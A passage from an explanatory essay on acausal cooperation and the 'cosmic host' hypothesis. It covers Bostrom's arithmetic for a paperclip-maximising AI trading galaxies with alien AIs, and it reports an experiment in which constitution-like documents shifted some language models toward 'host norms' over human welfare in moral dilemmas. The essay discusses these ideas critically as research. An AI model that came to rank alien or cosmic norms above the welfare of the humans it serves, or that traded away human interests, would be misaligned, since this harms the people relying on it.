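Suppose U₁ is proportional to the number of galaxies the AI uses for paperclips, it controls 10^11 galaxies, γ is 0.1, and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie. If no aliens make cookies at first, persuading 1 per cent of them to do so multiplies the AI's utility by 1.001, so it would give up as many as 10^8 galaxies in exchange. Bostrom's figure is 10^9, which seems to be a slip. He then assumes that aliens capture 1 per cent of this amount, that 1 per cent of them have human-friendly values, and that these values have 1 per cent of the influence within that group. With the corrected figure, humanity would receive about 100 galaxies instead of his 1,000.

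If many civilisations built AIs like this, an AI's behaviour would be a poor guide to its makers' values. The version based on instructions also requires some AIs to have values of their own, because if every AI only wanted to follow the instructions the others would give it, none would have any instructions to give.

### Experiments with language models

One project has tested whether instructions about the cosmic host change the choices of current language models. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* (2026), its main write-up, describes how language models played six ethical delegates and amended a 37-clause set of principles based on an early constitution for Anthropic's models. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's web page, the delegates included a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the cosmic host. Another model combined their amendments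 into documents that expressed either 10 or 90 per cent confidence in the host.

The researcher gave these documents to several models as instructions, then tested the models on 30 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma required a choice between human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. Without a document, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the host's norms 18 per cent of the time. This rose to 35 per cent with the 90 per cent document and fell by 15 percentage points with the 10 per cent document. With the 90 per cent document, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the host's norms only 3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.1 chose them less often.

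Another document omitted aliens, simulations and human welfare but kept the reasoning about choosing policies that similar agents could share. It moved Gemini 3 Pro Preview 25 points towards the host's norms, which suggests the model was responding to more than talk of aliens. But the document lacked the strict priority on preventing suffering found in the 90 per cent version, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

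According to the write-up, most results come from only three runs, and the models may have been matching patterns instead of reasoning. Language models also wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. The results show that instructions can change some models' answers to such stories, but they are very weak evidence about what superintelligences elsewhere would do, since all these models learned largely from human writing. Even so, the same document moved different models' answers in different directions, which does not support the idea that capable minds naturally converge on the host's norms.

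### Estimating values before serving them

In acausal cooperation, agents must estimate each other's values before they can serve them. The observer hoped to use cooperation to predict those values, so the argument may be circular.

Oesterheld replies that helpers don't need a complete description of others' values. People often help each other, although most can't describe even their own values in detail. An agent can also concentrate on the values it understands best and leave the rest to others. He recommends making sure that humanity's descendants cooperate in this way, because they will be better than we are at finding out what distant agents want.

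This answers the objection for superintelligences that can make good estimates, but not for the observer, who could be confident that they had found the right compromise without knowing what it was.

Cooperation could still make her task easier. Suppose 60 per cent of the cooperating minds want company and 40 per cent want theorems. Without cooperation, she would have to find out which goal a particular mind had. If all of them maximise the same weighted sum of the two goals, she can predict a mind's behaviour from that sum and the options open to it, so she needs to know about the group's goals instead of the individual's.

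But she can't calculate the sum without the weights. In the earlier example of universes A and B, the compromise would favour company if every mind counted equally, and theorems if simpler universes had more weight. The minds in A and B would also have to settle on the same weights. If they didn't, each group could sincerely try to serve the common good while working towards a different version of it.
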